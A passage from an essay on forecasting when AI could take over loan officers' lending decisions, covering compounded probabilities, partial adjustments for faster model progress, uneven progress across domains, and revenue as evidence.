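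These delays can overlap, because banks can collect data and run trials while models are still improving. But the early date is right only if every condition holds. Suppose the forecaster is 80% confident in each of four conditions: the trend continues, the capability transfers to lending, the data is available, and regulators give permission. If the four are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 41% (0.8^4), so December 2028 would be earlier than the forecaster's own median. In practice they are linked, since a very capable model would need less data and would make regulators more willing to approve it, so the combined chance is somewhere between 41% and 80%.

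Much of this uncertainty comes from ignorance rather than luck. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* suggests that someone who knew enough might be able to predict the arrival of AGI almost perfectly, unlike the result of a sports match. Today's methods either can or can't teach a model to judge borrowers, and one good experiment on that question could shift the forecast date by years.

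### Why one correction doesn't fit every forecast

Faster models shorten only the part of a forecast that depends on models, so the record on benchmarks doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier by the same proportion. Suppose a forecaster allows 24 months for AI to become a competent lender and another 36 for banks to test and approve it. If models improve 1.5 times as fast as expected, the first part falls by a third, from 24 months to 16, but the total falls by only 13%, from 60 months to 52. Cutting the whole forecast by a third would wrongly reduce it to 40 months.

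Progress has also been uneven across kinds of work. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, August 2026), Cotra scored ten predictions she had made in January. Overall, AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, but it was well ahead in mathematics and only about on schedule in video and logistics. She had given an 80% chance that AI could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. In August she still couldn't tell whether it could, and planning a wedding for 100 was clearly beyond it. A loan officer's work is more like planning that wedding than solving a mathematics problem, because it involves missing documents and evasive applicants.

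Cotra didn't think she should automatically raise her probabilities for more extreme milestones, such as AI that can take over AI research. One of her reasons was that she had chosen her test tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are disproportionately easy for AI. The same bias probably affects most of the benchmark questions that forecasters got wrong.

Accuracy on short-term questions is also weak evidence of whose long-term view to trust. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no meaningful correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks. The survey's forecasters were about right on benchmarks, and their median forecast for human-level AI was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress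 in 2026* notes that their accuracy on benchmarks would only "naively" put AI on track for 2030. Someone who predicted the same scores but thought them a poor guide to real work would have been just as accurate.

Revenue is the best argument for correcting forecasts more broadly. Customers paid much more for AI than even optimistic forecasters had predicted, so the underestimates were not confined to artificial tests. Epoch AI treats this as a possible counterexample to Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Higher revenue is a good reason to expect professionals to adopt AI tools sooner, but it is weaker evidence that AI will make their decisions sooner, because a bank pays for software that drafts its credit memos whether or not an officer still decides on every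 loan.

A forecaster may also have already corrected for earlier forecasts being too slow. Todd moved to the faster trend by the end of 2025, and the AI Futures Project based its November dates on an estimate that progress has roughly doubled in speed. Shortening those forecasts again because people's 2024 forecasts were too slow would count the same evidence twice.
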